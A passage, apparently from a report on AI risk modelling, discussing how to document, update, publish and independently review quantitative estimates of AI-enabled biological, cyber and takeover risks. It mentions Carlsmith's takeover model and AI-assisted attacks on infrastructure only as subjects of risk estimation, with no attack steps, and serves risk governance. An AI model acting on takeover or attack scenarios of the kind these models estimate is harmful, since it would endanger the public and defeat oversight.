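| Distributions | Each expert's first and final answers, and both the mean and the median of the total | Lorenz and Fritz for the first answers; the rest is a synthesis |
| Omitted routes | What the model leaves out, and whether its total is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound | Jackson and colleagues |
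| Update triggers | Events that should lead to a review, and the parameters they affect | Jackson and colleagues |

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* states some of this in one sentence, giving the endpoint (a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths), the year (2028) and the conditions (various AI abilities and safeguards).

Precise wording would also have made clear whether the 0.4 chance of an attack in the blackout model already accounted for the developer cutting off the group's access. The model's author could have asked for "the chance that a group attacks the grid with the system before 2036, given that the system exists and allowing for the developer's attempts to stop it". A second author would then have known not to add that barrier as a separate step.

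Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally wanted new evidence to trigger updates, in addition to scheduled updates. Their examples include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack and a core assumption that turns out to be false. Under that rule, the Hugging Face break-in and the December cyber range result would each have led SaferAI to review its 2025 models.

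### How much to publish, and who should check it

Publishing everything could help attackers as well as defenders. A detailed cyber model, for example, shows which steps of an attack are hardest and where AI helps most. Workshop participants therefore supported tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and only trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and parameters. Some thought that a model's structure would often be more useful to share than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and apply to fewer situations.

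This argument is weaker for takeover models like Carlsmith's, whose premises are too broad to help anyone plan an attack, so the whole list could be published for them. For a cyber model, the public version could include the endpoint, horizon, assumptions about safeguards, omitted categories of attack and total. Outsiders could then check whether two models estimate the same risk, but they couldn't put one model's numbers into the other. A trusted reviewer could make that swap and publish how much of the gap between the totals each step explains, without revealing the underlying numbers.

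Developers may also withhold information because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity. Participants suggested legal protection for those who report a danger in good faith before they have a fix. They also wanted a neutral organization to receive such reports, like the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to share information directly with regulators.

Some participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outsiders should challenge them, and they warned against letting an organization audit a developer it had previously helped. The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it is for outsiders to be fully independent. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's systems worth about $400,000. OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators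 stand by their conclusions, but they write that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in the future influenced some of their decisions about the text. A reviewer with a legal right to the data would have less reason to worry about discouraging such invitations.

Participants also discussed an assessment body modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would combine the results of independently built models. Jackson and colleagues warn that the climate panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI developers would similarly have commercial reasons to push for low risk estimates. A smaller, more specialized body might work faster but find it harder to win trust or obtain information. Either kind of body could publish each model's total next to the combined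 estimate, so readers could see which results had been played down to reach a compromise.
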